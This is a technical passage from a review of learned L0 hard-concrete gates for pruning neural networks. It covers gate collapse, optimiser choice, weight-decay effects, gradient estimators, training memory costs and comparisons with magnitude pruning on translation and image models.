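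Accuracy probably suffers because the gates haven't separated by the time the constraint takes over. The constraint pushes equally on all gates at the same location, so only the data loss can separate useful gates from useless ones. If the locations are still similar at that point, the gates close at almost the same time, and which weights survive is largely chance.

This account is an inference, but it fits what Gallego-Posada and colleagues saw with shared gates. In a Wide ResNet with a gate learning rate of 0.1 and a target of 70%, the gate medians moved towards zero without spreading out. Whenever such a network became noticeably sparse, it did about as well as random guessing. They don't show the medians for per-weight gates, so the explanation would still need checking there.

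Gates recover slowly after a drop because a nearly closed gate rarely gets a nonzero gradient from the data loss. In the TinyImageNet runs, a gate open 1% of the time would get one only about ten times per epoch, so if the gate on a useful weight closes by mistake, it may stay closed.

### Adam and the noise hypothesis

Gallego-Posada and colleagues got their per-weight ResNet-18 to work by training the gates with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, at a learning rate of 0.03. They kept SGD for the free weights. The density then fell steadily to a 5% target without ruining accuracy.

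Adam divides the running average of a parameter's gradients by their typical recent size, so a gate with tiny but consistent gradients moves by nearly the full learning rate each step. At a learning rate of 0.03, it would cover the distance of about 4.5 from its starting location to the closing threshold in roughly 150 steps.

Adam adds a small constant to the denominator of its update to avoid dividing by zero, and this constant could matter with millions of gates. Common software sets it to $10^{-8}$, which is as large as the constraint's gradient on each gate in the example with a million gates. If a gate received only that gradient, the constant would halve its steps, and with more gates the steps would be smaller still.

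Gallego-Posada and colleagues suggest a different reason for Adam's success. A per-weight gate is trained using only the slope of its own weight, and a small batch of training examples gives a noisy estimate of that slope. A shared gate adds up the slopes of many weights. If the useful parts of the slopes agree and the noise is independent, the sum for a filter of 1,440 weights has 1,440 times the signal of a single weight but only about 38 times the noise.

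They did not test this hypothesis. Adam changes both the step size and the response to noise, so we can't tell from its success which problem it solved. The failed SGD runs suggest that small steps were not the only problem, because a higher learning rate eventually moved the gates. Training with SGD and much larger batches would test the noise explanation more directly.

### Would Adam have saved the ResNet-50?

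Gallego-Posada and colleagues point out that the failed ResNet experiments did not use an adaptive optimiser for the gates, and they leave open whether Adam alone would have been enough. Some indirect evidence suggests that Adam might have helped. Gale and colleagues trained their translation models with it, and the same kind of per-weight gates produced sparse networks that still worked. But those models also differed from the ResNets in architecture and task.

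The two sets of image experiments differed in other ways too. Gallego-Posada and colleagues used a smaller ResNet, smaller images and a constraint instead of a fixed penalty. They also put no gates on the first convolutional layer, the final layer or the shortcut connections, all of which Gale and colleagues gated.

Leaving the first layer dense may have mattered. It holds only 0.037% of the ResNet-50's parameters, but all information about the image passes through it. When Gale and colleagues used magnitude pruning to remove 98% of the weights, only one of their configurations finished training without numerical errors. Networks with a dense first layer trained without these errors. Gale and colleagues did not report a similar test with learned gates.

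In their search, the failures occurred with and without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the whole cause. The failures also occurred with several starting densities, which makes a poor choice of starting density a less likely explanation.

### When a whole layer closes

Gate collapse is hard to reverse because a closed layer blocks the gradients that could reopen it. When every gate in a layer is zero, the gates' location parameters and the underlying weights receive no gradient from the data loss, and no gradient passes through the layer to earlier ones. In a residual network, shortcut connections can still carry gradients around the layer, but its own gates receive none.

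Random sampling occasionally reopens a gate. If a layer has 160 shared gates and each is open 0.1% of the time, all of them are closed in about 85% of steps. Meanwhile, a fixed penalty keeps pushing the gates' locations down, though more and more weakly.

Gallego-Posada and colleagues attribute the collapses in their experiments, which all occurred with shared gates, to penalties that were too high. In the Wide ResNets, a coefficient of 1 on each layer's density caused a collapse on both CIFAR datasets, but a single coefficient of 1 on the whole network's density did not.

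The number of gates in each average may explain the difference. A density term for one layer divides by that layer's 160 to 640 gates, whereas the network's density divides by all 4,480. Ignoring the data loss, a gate in the smallest layers would go from its starting point to half closed in about 50 steps, before the network has learned much. With the single coefficient, it would take about 1,200 steps. This can't explain every collapse, because the ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet collapsed even with a single coefficient of 1, where the same calculation gives about 6,000 steps, or six epochs.

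None of the constrained runs reported by Gallego-Posada and colleagues collapsed, even with per-weight gates and a 1% density target. The multiplier starts at zero, which gives the network time to learn, and dual restarts reset it to zero once the density meets the target. A separate target for each layer protects best against collapse, because a single target for the whole network could still let every gate in one layer close.

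*DynamicGate MLP Conditional Computation via Learned Structural Dropout and Input Dependent Gating* (2026) gives similar warnings for input-dependent gates, which open when their probability exceeds a threshold. It attributes early collapse to a strong gate penalty or a low temperature, and recommends logging the average gate probability and the average value of the thresholded gates. If the probability stays high while the gates go to zero, the threshold is too high. If the probability falls quickly, the penalty is rising too fast or the temperature is too low. A collapse at the start of a new training phase suggests that several settings changed at once.

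For hard-concrete gates, it helps to log both the expected density and the share of gates whose median is nonzero in each layer, since the two can differ greatly.

### Weight decay that closes gates

After Gallego-Posada and colleagues raised the gate learning rate, their Wide ResNets became much sparser than they had specified. With shared gates and a target of 70% open gates in each layer, about 60% of the gates in the first gated layer had a median of zero, twice the intended 30%.

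They traced this to the weight-decay term of Louizos and colleagues, $c\sum_j p_j\tilde\theta_j^2$. Training can reduce this term by shrinking the free weights or by closing their gates. The multiplier can't correct the resulting excess sparsity, because it can't go negative to push gates open.

The effect could be just as strong with one gate per weight. At the weight-decay coefficient used in these experiments, 0.0005, a free weight of 0.05 adds about 0.00000125 to the penalty for keeping its gate open. In a layer with a million gates, a multiplier of 1 adds only 0.000001. These figures again come from the formulas, not from measurements.

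The repair is to treat the open probability as a constant when computing the slopes of the weight-decay term:

$$c\sum_j \operatorname{stop\text{-}grad}(p_j)\,\tilde\theta_j^2.$$

The stop-gradient operation leaves the value of $p_j$ unchanged but stops gradients from flowing through it to the location parameter. Weight decay still shrinks the free weights, but only the data loss and the density constraint move the gates.

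Gallego-Posada and colleagues tested this repair by training the same starting network with and without it, at gate learning rates of 0.1, 1 and 6. At the two higher rates, the repair brought the share of closed gates close to the intended 30%. At 0.1, the gates stalled either way. The researchers also used the repair for per-weight gates whenever they applied weight decay, but they report no comparison without it for that case.

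Multiplier overshoot can also leave a network too sparse. In an overshoot, the multiplier is still positive after the density has fallen below the target. If the density stays too low while the multiplier is zero, weight decay is a more likely cause.

### Gradient estimators with less noise

Another approach is to change how training estimates the gates' slopes. L0-ARM, the coin-flip method of Li and Ji, draws a uniform number $u_j$ for each gate, then opens the gate in its first run of the network if $u_j > 1-\pi_j$ and in its second if $u_j < \pi_j$. The estimated slope is

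$$\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{second}}\big)\left(u_j - \tfrac12\right).$$

In the earlier example of a single gate with $\pi = 0.5$, the loss is 2.00 with the gate open and 2.01 with it closed. L0-ARM's estimates all lie between −0.005 and 0 and average −0.0025, the true slope. REINFORCE's estimates are either +1.000 or −1.005. Li and Ji also tested a version called L0-AR, which needs only one run of the network. Its estimates are unbiased too, but noisier.

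With shared gates, both versions removed about half of the gated part of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, while hard-concrete gates removed nothing. The pruned networks had an accuracy of 95.6% to 95.7%, compared with 96.1% to 96.2% for the hard-concrete networks. Li and Ji credit the better pruning to their estimator, but other differences could explain much of it.

The hard-concrete networks in this comparison used a learning rate of 0.1, at which gates stall. With a rate of 6 and a 50% target, Gallego-Posada and colleagues later kept about 49% of the weights at an average accuracy of 96.0%. Li and Ji also made the sigmoid that turns a gate's parameter into a probability seven times steeper, because the ordinary one pruned poorly. At the same learning rate, this makes the penalty change the probability 49 times as fast, which is similar in size to the 60-fold increase in the gate learning rate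 from 0.1 to 6.

The penalty coefficient had little effect on how much Li and Ji pruned. Doubling it changed the share of weights removed by at most 1.6 percentage points on either CIFAR dataset. An unbiased gradient estimate also doesn't guarantee more pruning. In their fully connected digit classifier, which again used shared gates and the same coefficient for all three methods, L0-AR removed 70% of the weights, hard-concrete gates 74% and L0-ARM 87%.

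*Dep-L0* (2021) changes the gates in another way, by modelling dependencies between them. Each gate controls a whole filter. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the method removed 37% of the parameters and lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. Independent gates can work there too. Gallego-Posada and colleagues used shared hard-concrete gates with a 70% target, and removed 36% of the parameters with a loss of 1.6 points.

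L0-ARM may be less suitable for individual weights, which Li and Ji did not test. Every gate's estimate uses the same difference in loss between two runs, multiplied by the gate's own random number. With a million gates that are each open 99% of the time, the two runs differ in about 20,000 gates, so the effect of any one gate is hard to separate from the effects of the others. With hard-concrete gates, backpropagation computes a separate gradient for each weight.

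## Memory and compute cost of one gate per weight

Gallego-Posada and colleagues note that one gate per weight doubles the number of trainable parameters. Training stores a gradient for every gate, and Adam keeps additional values for each one. The memory for parameters and their training state can more than double, because the program also stores a sampled value of every gate.

### Training memory, item by item

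Without gates, training with Adam in 32-bit precision stores four 4-byte numbers for each weight, or 16 bytes in total: the weight's value, its gradient, and running averages of the gradient and its square. The location parameter of a per-weight gate needs the same four numbers, so it adds another 16 bytes per weight.

The forward pass creates two more numbers for each weight, the sampled gate and the effective weight. The backward pass uses the effective weight to pass gradients to earlier layers, and the sampled gate to compute the gradients of the free weight and the location. These two numbers add 8 bytes per weight, for a total of 40, which is 2.5 times the memory needed without gates.

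The program doesn't have to store the random noise, because it can compute each gate's slope from the gate's value. The slope is zero when the gate is exactly 0 or 1. But automatic differentiation software may store intermediate results anyway, and each extra one takes 4 bytes per weight.

Mixed precision, the usual way to train large models, multiplies matrices in 16-bit numbers but keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight so that small updates aren't lost to rounding. Without gates, this still takes 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the 16-bit copy, 2 for the gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy and 8 for the averages. With gates, it takes 32 bytes: 14 each for the free weight and the location, and 2 each for the sampled gate and the effective weight.

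The locations should stay in 32 bits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 2.94 (the starting location at a dropout rate of 5%) are about 0.016 apart, so rounding would cancel any update smaller than about 0.008.

A user who starts from a pretrained network can also freeze its weights and train only the gates. Frozen weights need no gradients or averages, which saves 12 bytes per weight. These are the totals, with 1 GB as a billion bytes:

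| What training adjusts | Bytes per weight | 100 million weights | 1 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, either precision | 16 | 1.6 GB | 16 GB | 112 GB |
| Weights and gates, 32-bit | 40 | 4.0 GB | 40 GB | 280 GB |
| Weights and gates, mixed precision | 32 | 3.2 GB | 32 GB | 224 GB |
| Gates only, 32-bit | 28 | 2.8 GB | 28 GB | 196 GB |
| Gates only, mixed precision | 20 | 2.0 GB | 20 GB | 140 GB |

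At 7 billion weights, the 32-bit version with gates needs at least four 80 GB processors before it processes any data. Even training only the gates takes more memory than ordinary training of all the weights.

The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that each layer keeps for the backward pass. Their memory grows with the amount of data in a batch, and per-weight gates hardly change it. If a model with a billion weights needs 40 GB for activations, adding gates in mixed precision raises the total from 56 GB to 72 GB, an increase of 29%.

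### Memory in practice

In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning*, Guo, Rush and Kim (2020) put a hard-concrete gate on every weight of BERT-large, a language model with 340 million weights. Each gate multiplies a learned change to a pretrained weight, so they also had to store the frozen original weights. They found the extra memory manageable because activations took up most of the processor's memory, but warned that the extra memory could become a problem in larger models.

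*LEAP* (Mozaffari, Hourri and colleagues, 2026) trained one gate per weight on frozen language models with up to 8 billion weights. Its gates closely resemble the ordinary concrete gate, without stretching or clipping. For models of up to 3 billion weights, training fitted on a single H100 processor, and activations again took up most of the memory. The 8-billion-weight model had to be split across four H100s.

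At 20 bytes per weight, a model with 3 billion weights would fill 60 GB of an H100's 80 GB, leaving too little for activations to be the largest part of memory use. Mozaffari and colleagues therefore probably stored some of the numbers at lower precision than the table assumes.

*MaskLLM* (2024) learns which two of every four neighbouring weights to keep, using six numbers per group, or 1.5 per weight. In *MaskPro*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured MaskLLM's memory use at 331 GB, activations included, for a frozen model with 7 billion weights. Magnitude pruning of the same model took 13 GB.

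Shared gates avoid nearly all of this overhead. Huang and colleagues use one gate per attention head or feed-forward channel. With this scheme, LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 11,008 channels, needs about 353,000 gates. These take less than 6 MB at 16 bytes each, whereas per-weight gates would add 168 GB in 32-bit training. According to *MaskPrune* (2025), methods that learn masks have used one mask for a whole module because language models are so large.

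### The cost of sampling

Matrix products take about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Sampling a gate, computing its slopes and updating its location parameter might take 50 operations per gate, but only once per training step. In a batch of 2,048 tokens, the matrix products take about 12,300 operations per weight, so the gates would add only about 0.4%.

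The measured overhead is much higher. Gale and colleagues trained their translation models with batches of 2,048 tokens, and magnitude pruning ran 1.24 times as fast as per-weight hard-concrete gates, so it could have completed 620,000 steps in the time gated training took for its 500,000.

Counting operations probably underestimates the cost of the gates because memory access takes most of the time. The gate calculations use each number only once or twice after loading it, while a matrix product uses it many times.

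Gale and colleagues also report that variational dropout, a different method that learns a noise level for every weight, more than doubled memory use on ResNet-50. This figure does not measure the memory use of L0 gates.

Sampling the gates takes the same amount of compute whatever the batch size, so it is a larger share of the work when batches are small. Guo and colleagues used batches of 5 to 16 examples, and their training took 1.5 to 2 times as long per batch as ordinary fine-tuning. Mozaffari and colleagues used about a million tokens per step, so sampling should be a much smaller share of the work if the program draws the gates only once per step.

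Sun and colleagues timed an extreme case, their own method MaskPro, which learns masks without a backward pass. On a model with 7 billion weights, sampling took 2.33 seconds of each 2.71-second step. On a model with 13 billion weights, sampling took about twice as long. Hard-concrete gates should take less time per weight to sample, because MaskPro has to draw weights without replacement within each group, but their sampling time also grows with the size of the model.

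Freezing the weights saves memory but little computation. Training the gates still requires the gradient of the loss with respect to every effective weight, which takes the same matrix product as ordinary training. Mozaffari and colleagues needed 276 processor-hours to learn the gates of the 8-billion-weight model over 2,000 steps. The simpler pruning methods they compared against finish in minutes on one processor.

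### Why closed gates don't speed up training

Graphics processors multiply matrices in small blocks, and an ordinary program can skip a block only if every weight in it is zero. If a random 10% of the weights are nonzero, the chance that a block of 16 by 16 weights is entirely zero is $0.9^{256}$, or about two in a trillion. Even if only 1% are nonzero, only about 8% of the blocks would be entirely zero, so the program would still multiply by nearly all the zeros.

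Specialised sparse programs can store the positions of the nonzero weights and compute with only those weights. But hard-concrete gates are resampled at every training step, so the program would have to rebuild its list of positions at every step. It could also skip few weights early in training, when up to 99% of the gates are open. A sparse program becomes more useful once the gates have fixed values, for example during a final stage of training that adjusts only the surviving weights.

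### After training

Once its gates are folded into the weights, the finished network needs no more memory or compute to run than any other network with the same pattern of zeros. The same is true of the models of Mozaffari and colleagues, who discard their gate parameters after training.

The zeros save storage only if the file format takes advantage of them. *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for a common format that stores each nonzero weight with its column number. A weight takes 2 bytes and its column number takes 4, so a matrix with $m$ rows, $n$ columns and $z$ nonzero weights takes

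$$6z + 4(m+1) \text{ bytes}, \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad 2mn \text{ bytes for the full matrix}.$$

The sparse format is smaller only when the density is below about one third. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 33.6 MB stored densely, 10.1 MB in the sparse format at 10% density, and 50.3 MB at 50% density. Marking each position with a single bit works better at higher densities. The marks take 2.1 MB, so the total at 50% density would be 18.9 MB.

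Scattered zeros can now also speed up a trained language model. Mozaffari and colleagues cite a program called MACKO, whose developers report that a 7-billion-weight model with half its weights removed runs 1.5 times as fast. Mozaffari and colleagues did not measure the speed of their own models.

### Ways to reduce the memory

The program can discard the sampled gates and effective weights after each layer's forward pass, then recreate them from the same random seed during the backward pass. This requires sampling every gate twice, but it doesn't change the result and saves nearly 8 bytes per weight in 32-bit training, or up to 56 GB for 7 billion weights.

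Gating only some of the layers saves memory in proportion to the number of weights left ungated, but those weights stay dense. If half of a network's weights have gates, 32-bit training takes an average of 28 bytes per weight instead of 40, and the network's overall density can't go below 50%. Guo and colleagues tried gates on only one group of fully connected layers and got much worse results. However, their method kept all the other weights at their pretrained values, so the test is weak evidence about networks where the ungated weights can still train.

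A related option is to prune one block of layers at a time. *Wanda++* (2025) does this for language models, without learned gates, so its memory use depends on the size of a block, not the whole model. A block of LLaMA-2-7B has about 200 million weights. Training them with gates in 32-bit precision would need about 8 GB. But each block then learns to reproduce its original output, and Mozaffari and colleagues object that small errors in separate layers can build up through a deep network.

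Freezing the weights requires a network that already works, and the surviving weights can't adjust to make up for the ones the gates remove. Mozaffari and colleagues suggest a short round of fine-tuning afterwards, which needs no memory for the gates because the mask is fixed.

Storing Adam's two averages in 8 bits each would save 6 bytes per trained number. With frozen weights and mixed precision, the total for 7 billion weights would fall from 140 GB to 98 GB. However, gates often have tiny gradients, and a coarse format may round their squares to zero. For example, a gradient of 0.000001 has a square of $10^{-12}$. If that were rounded to zero, the denominator in Adam's update would contain only its small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, and the gate's next step would be about 100 times too large. Formats designed for optimisers reduce this danger, but a user should still check the small gradients.

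Replacing Adam with SGD and momentum would save 4 bytes per gate, but SGD with momentum failed when Gallego-Posada and colleagues used it on a ResNet-18 with one gate per weight. Mozaffari and colleagues mention the safer option of dividing the gate parameters and their averages among several processors. This reduces the memory needed on each processor but not the total, and it requires more communication.

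MaskPro saves memory by avoiding backpropagation. It used 36 GB on the 7-billion-weight model, about a ninth of what MaskLLM needed. It estimates gradients from the loss of sampled masks, as in REINFORCE, so the estimates are noisy and the method depends on a good starting mask. It reached an average accuracy of 49.6% in about 10,000 steps when it started from a mask made by an existing pruning method, but only 42.4% after 70,000 steps when it started from a random mask.

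The gate locations could also come from a smaller set of parameters. *Parameter-Efficient Sparsity for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2022) scores each weight by its absolute value plus a learned correction. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices, plus one number per row and one per column. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with an inner width of 8, this takes 73,728 learned numbers instead of 16.8 million. The scores still differ from weight to weight, but the corrections can't all be set independently.

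On BERT-base, the method from Li and colleagues trained 2.9 million parameters, compared with 195 million for L0 gates or for movement pruning, which learns one score per weight. Part of this saving came from restricting the weight updates in the same way. At 10% density, the method averaged 76.0 on a set of language tests, compared with 75.9 for movement pruning. At 50% density, it scored lower than movement pruning, 81.1 against 82.1. The method keeps the highest-scoring weights without any random gates, so it is still unclear whether hard-concrete gates would train well with locations generated this way.

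A mask computed from the weights needs no extra learned parameters. Magnitude pruning and training that keeps only the largest weights both work this way, but they choose which weights to keep by size alone. Storing the mask takes as little as one bit per weight. For 7 billion weights that is less than 1 GB, compared with the 112 GB that 32-bit training needs for the gates' locations, gradients and averages.

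## Per-weight gates compared with magnitude pruning in networks trained from scratch

Few experiments compare per-weight gates with magnitude pruning at the same density. The two main ones, on translation models in 2019 and on image classifiers in 2022, had nearly opposite results for the densities at which gates help.

### Translation models

Gale and colleagues trained a Transformer, the architecture that most language models use, to translate English into German on WMT 2014, a standard collection of sentence pairs. They do not state the model's size, but they followed the training procedure of the base Transformer, which has about 65 million parameters. They pruned the fully connected layers and the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token), which together contain 99.87% of the parameters.

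The comparison included hard-concrete gates, gradual magnitude pruning, variational dropout and random pruning. After training, variational dropout removes the weights with the highest learned noise levels. Random pruning removes weights at random and never restores them, so any useful method should do better.

Every run lasted 500,000 steps, and each method had its own hyperparameter search. The search for the gates covered the size of the penalty coefficient, whether it stayed constant or rose during training, and the amounts of dropout and label smoothing. The search for magnitude pruning covered when pruning started and stopped, how often it happened, and the same two regularisers. The study included more than 4,000 experiments, counting the ResNet-50 runs.

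The experiment measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on overlap with human translations. The unpruned model averaged 27.29 over five runs. These are the scores of the best models that Gale and colleagues released:

| Density | Hard-concrete gates | Magnitude pruning | Variational dropout | Random pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.72 | 26.33 | 26.26 | 24.56 |
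| 40% | 26.16 | 25.94 | 25.37 | 24.45 |
| 30% | 25.29 | 25.21 | 25.08 | 24.01 |
| 20% | 24.15 | 24.65 | 24.33 | 23.15 |
| 10% | 20.05 | 23.26 | 21.43 | 20.67 |
| 5% | 19.78 | 20.75 | 19.13 | 17.42 |
| 2% | 16.83 | 16.37 | 14.45 | 10.94 |

Gates scored highest at densities of 30% and above, but their lead over magnitude pruning shrank from 0.39 points to 0.08 as density fell. Magnitude pruning scored higher from 20% down to 5%. At 2% the gates scored higher again, but both models had lost more than 10 points.

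Each score comes from the best of many runs, with no estimate of how much it would vary on a repeat, so differences of less than half a point mean little. Magnitude pruning's lead of 3.2 points at 10% density is much larger, but the gated model's score there looks oddly low. It is below the score for random pruning and only 0.27 points above the gated model with half as many weights. Interpolating linearly between the gated scores at 20% and 5% gives about 21.2, which is still two points below magnitude pruning. A penalty doesn't let the user choose the density, so perhaps few well-tuned runs happened to end near 10%.

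The two methods also distributed the remaining weights differently across layers. In the best model at 10% density, the gates kept more than the average share of weights in the embeddings, the feed-forward layers and the output projections of the attention layers. They removed more from the query and value projections, two of the matrices that attention applies to its inputs. Magnitude pruning kept the same share in every layer. Gale and colleagues had expected the learned distribution to help, since earlier work had found that uneven densities are important for high compression. They did not try magnitude pruning with the layer densities that the gates had learned, which would have shown whether the gates lost accuracy because of their distribution or for some other reason.

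Gale and colleagues' ResNet-50 experiments suggest that equal layer densities may have limited magnitude pruning's performance. Learned gates produced no usable sparse ResNet-50, but variational dropout did, and at 5% density it reached 71.91% accuracy, compared with 70.59% for magnitude pruning. When they left the first layer dense, kept 20% of the last layer and trained for 1.5 times as many steps, magnitude pruning reached 72.71%. Together, the better layer densities and longer training reversed the ranking, and the translation baseline had neither.

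Gale and colleagues concluded that simple magnitude pruning gives comparable or better results for less computation. The translation scores support this, since the gates' lead at high densities is small and magnitude pruning trained faster. They note that longer training can improve a Transformer by as much as 2 BLEU, so spending the saved time on training could add more than the 0.39 points. But they chose the penalty by hand and did not vary the gates' other settings in the translation runs. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the gates as Louizos and colleagues designed them, but weaker evidence about gates with a density constraint.

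### Image classifiers with a density constraint

Gallego-Posada and colleagues introduced the sparsity constraint. They trained per-weight gates with a separate density target for each layer, using two MNIST digit classifiers and a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet. They trained each gated network once, for 200 epochs on MNIST or 120 on TinyImageNet.

For magnitude pruning, they first trained a dense network for the same number of epochs. They then removed the smallest weights in each layer in a single step and fine-tuned the rest, again for as many epochs. The table gives the best validation error, in per cent, with magnitude pruning after all its fine-tuning:

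| Target density | Fully connected, gates | Fully connected, magnitude | LeNet-5, gates | LeNet-5, magnitude | ResNet-18, gates | ResNet-18, magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.45 | 1.89 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 42.06 | 39.27 |
| 10% | 1.51 | 2.48 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 42.54 | 41.25 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 3.69 | 0.89 | 2.39 | 43.98 | 43.75 |
| 1% | 1.92 | 55.45 | 1.26 | 88.76 | 47.24 | 69.00 |

On MNIST, the gated networks had lower errors than the magnitude-pruned networks at every density. The fully connected network with 5% of its gates open had a lower error than the dense network, 1.64% against 1.72%. The random gates may have reduced overfitting, as dropout does.

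At 1% density, magnitude pruning left the LeNet-5 no more accurate than guessing. Its first layer has 20 filters with 25 weights each, so keeping 1% leaves five weights, and at least 15 filters no longer respond to the image. Gallego-Posada and colleagues attribute the failure to such small layers. They also point out that the gated networks had the same layers and the same targets, so accurate networks exist at about this density, even if fine-tuning a pruned network doesn't produce them.

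On TinyImageNet, magnitude pruning had the lower error at 20%, 10% and 5%, by 2.8, 1.3 and 0.2 points. Gallego-Posada and colleagues suggest that the ResNet-18 is easier to fine-tune because it is much larger than the digit classifiers. At 1%, the gated network had the lower error, by almost 22 points.

The gated ResNet-18 seems to have lost accuracy for reasons other than missing weights. At 20% density, its error was already 3.4 points above the dense network's 38.64%, while a magnitude-pruned network at the same density came within 0.6 points of the dense one. Reducing the gated network's density from 20% to 5% added only another 1.9 points. The cause could be the noise in the gates or the lack of further training once the gates had settled.

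### Unequal densities

Magnitude pruning met each target density exactly, but the gated networks missed the 1% target, with expected densities from 1.55% to 2.62%. Gallego-Posada and colleagues say that more tuning of the multiplier's step size could correct this on MNIST. The gated networks' realised densities are unknown and could be almost twice the expected ones.

This uncertainty doesn't change the MNIST result. The fully connected network with a 5% target had an expected density of 5.05%, so it kept less than 10.1% of its weights. Its error of 1.64% is still well below the 2.48% that magnitude pruning reached at 10% density. In the same comparison for LeNet-5, the error was 0.89% with gates and 1.32% with magnitude pruning.

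The gates' large lead on TinyImageNet at 1% is less secure. Magnitude pruning had an error of 69.00% at 1% density and 43.75% at 5%. A straight line between these points, with density on a logarithmic scale, gives an error of about 59% at the gated network's expected density of 1.87% and about 48% at its maximum possible density of 3.74%. The gates' lead would then be about 12 points at the expected density but only about 1 point at the maximum. These are rough estimates because nobody measured magnitude pruning at either density.

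Overall density can also hide differences in small layers. If every gate in LeNet-5's first layer had stayed open, the density of the whole network would have risen by only about 0.12 percentage points. Gallego-Posada and colleagues do not list the final density of each layer, so we can't tell whether the gated network worked with about five weights in that layer.

### Unequal training

Magnitude pruning had twice as many epochs in total as the gates. For the ResNet-18, Gallego-Posada and colleagues also report the error at intermediate points in fine-tuning, which shows how much the extra epochs mattered:

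| Density | Gates, 120 epochs | Magnitude, 120 epochs | Magnitude, 160 epochs | Magnitude, 200 epochs | Magnitude, 240 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42.06 | 43.45 | 39.81 | 39.35 | 39.27 |
| 10% | 42.54 | 54.06 | 42.19 | 41.45 | 41.25 |
| 5% | 43.98 | 75.44 | 46.00 | 44.21 | 43.75 |

With 120 epochs each, the gates had lower errors than magnitude pruning at all three densities, but the pruned networks had no fine-tuning, and magnitude pruning is rarely used without it. After 40 epochs of fine-tuning, magnitude pruning had clearly lower error at 20% density and slightly lower error at 10%. At 5%, it needed the full 240 epochs to match the gates' error. An equal comparison could have split 120 epochs between dense training and fine-tuning, or trained the gated network for another 120 epochs with its gates fixed.

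The magnitude baseline was also weaker than the one in the translation experiment. Removing 95% of the weights in one step raised the ResNet-18's error from 38.64% to 75.44%. The remaining weights could then adjust only slowly, because fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.0001. Dense training had started at 0.1 and reached 0.0001 only in its last 30 epochs. Gradual pruning instead removes a few weights at a time while the learning rate is still high, and it lets mistakenly removed weights return.

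This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the two experiments. In the translation models, gates did relatively well at high densities and worse between 20% and 5%. The ResNet-18 showed the opposite pattern, which fits this explanation because removing nearly all the weights at once does the most damage at low densities. The tasks and architectures also differed, so only a gradual pruning run on TinyImageNet could confirm it.

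Tuning favoured the gates on TinyImageNet. Gallego-Posada and colleagues switched the gates to Adam after SGD failed and chose a different multiplier step size for each density, while magnitude pruning used the same fine-tuning rate throughout. Magnitude pruning still had lower errors at 20% and 10% density, which makes these results more convincing. The MNIST figures are averages over three runs, but neither the number of runs nor the variation is reported for TinyImageNet, so the 0.2-point difference at 5% density is best read as a tie.

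### Later comparisons

In 2025, Gao and colleagues compared hard-concrete gates with their own form of magnitude pruning on a small language-modelling task. Their pruning method steadily reduces the number of weights it keeps over the first half of training. The gated models had a slightly higher loss than the pruned models at every sparsity level.

Two changes were meant to improve the gates. The first was to start a fixed share of them closed, instead of starting them all at about the same location. The second was to stop the penalty from falling below a set minimum, because strong penalties often closed every gate and ended learning. Below that minimum the penalty has zero gradient, so it stops pushing gates shut, much as a Lagrange multiplier does after a dual restart.

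This comparison uses a strong magnitude baseline, which the ResNet-18 experiment lacked. But Gao and colleagues tuned their own method extensively, including its learning-rate schedule, gradient clipping and optimiser settings, and they do not describe a similar search for the gates. They also did not use a density constraint. The result agrees with the translation experiment at low densities, but a small difference in loss could come from tuning.

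Other recent work compares magnitude pruning with dynamic sparse training, which keeps the network sparse throughout training and regularly replaces some of its connections. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* notes that these methods also use magnitude to choose which weights to remove. Dynamic sparse training could save computation during training, which L0 relaxations do not, as *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) points out.

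Dynamic sparse training has not clearly produced better networks than magnitude pruning. *JaxPruner*, Google Research's library of pruning methods, reports 75.5% accuracy for a ResNet-50 with magnitude pruning, compared with 74.8% for RigL and 74.6% for SET, which are both dynamic methods. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025), two versions of RigL also did worse than magnitude pruning at the same sparsity in a language model with 30 million parameters.

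*Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) supports gradual pruning as the baseline. Its method trains the network without pruning, then removes weights at a steady rate, then fine-tunes at the target density. On a ResNet-18 with 27.1% of its weights left, this method was 4.62 percentage points more accurate than the lottery-ticket method, which repeatedly prunes a network, resets the surviving weights to their starting values and retrains them. None of these comparisons with dynamic or lottery-ticket methods included hard-concrete gates. Their results also can't be combined with the earlier ones because the networks and training schedules differ.

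### What a fair test would equalise

A fair test would compare networks at the same realised density, either over the whole network or layer by layer. The experimenter could train the gates, count the surviving weights in each layer, and prune another network by magnitude to the same layer densities. A second magnitude-pruning run could rank all the weights together, so that the ranking determined each layer's density. If the gates did better only against a run that gave every layer the same density, their advantage would lie in how they distributed weights across layers.

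Both methods should also have the same total computation, including the dense phase and the final fine-tuning. Because training with gates takes longer per step, the test should report results at equal training time as well as at equal epochs. Magnitude pruning should be gradual, and the gated network should have a final stage with fixed gates so its weights can adjust to the network the user will run.

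Each method would need its own learning rate at each density. Gao and colleagues found that sparser models need higher rates, and scaled theirs inversely with the square root of the number of nonzero weights. Under this rule, going from 20% density to 5% doubles the learning rate. A single rate for all densities could therefore favour one method. The learning-rate searches should have equal budgets, and the final settings should be run with several random seeds.

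It would also help to test each method's choice of weights separately from their training. This could be done by applying the pattern chosen by each method to a copy of the same trained dense network, then fine-tuning both copies in the same way. Retraining each sparse pattern from scratch would be a poor test. Gale and colleagues did this with patterns from magnitude pruning, using both the original starting weights and new random ones, and the retrained networks did worse than those pruned during training. With new random weights, even twice as many steps did not close the gap.

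## Pruning pretrained language models with learned gates

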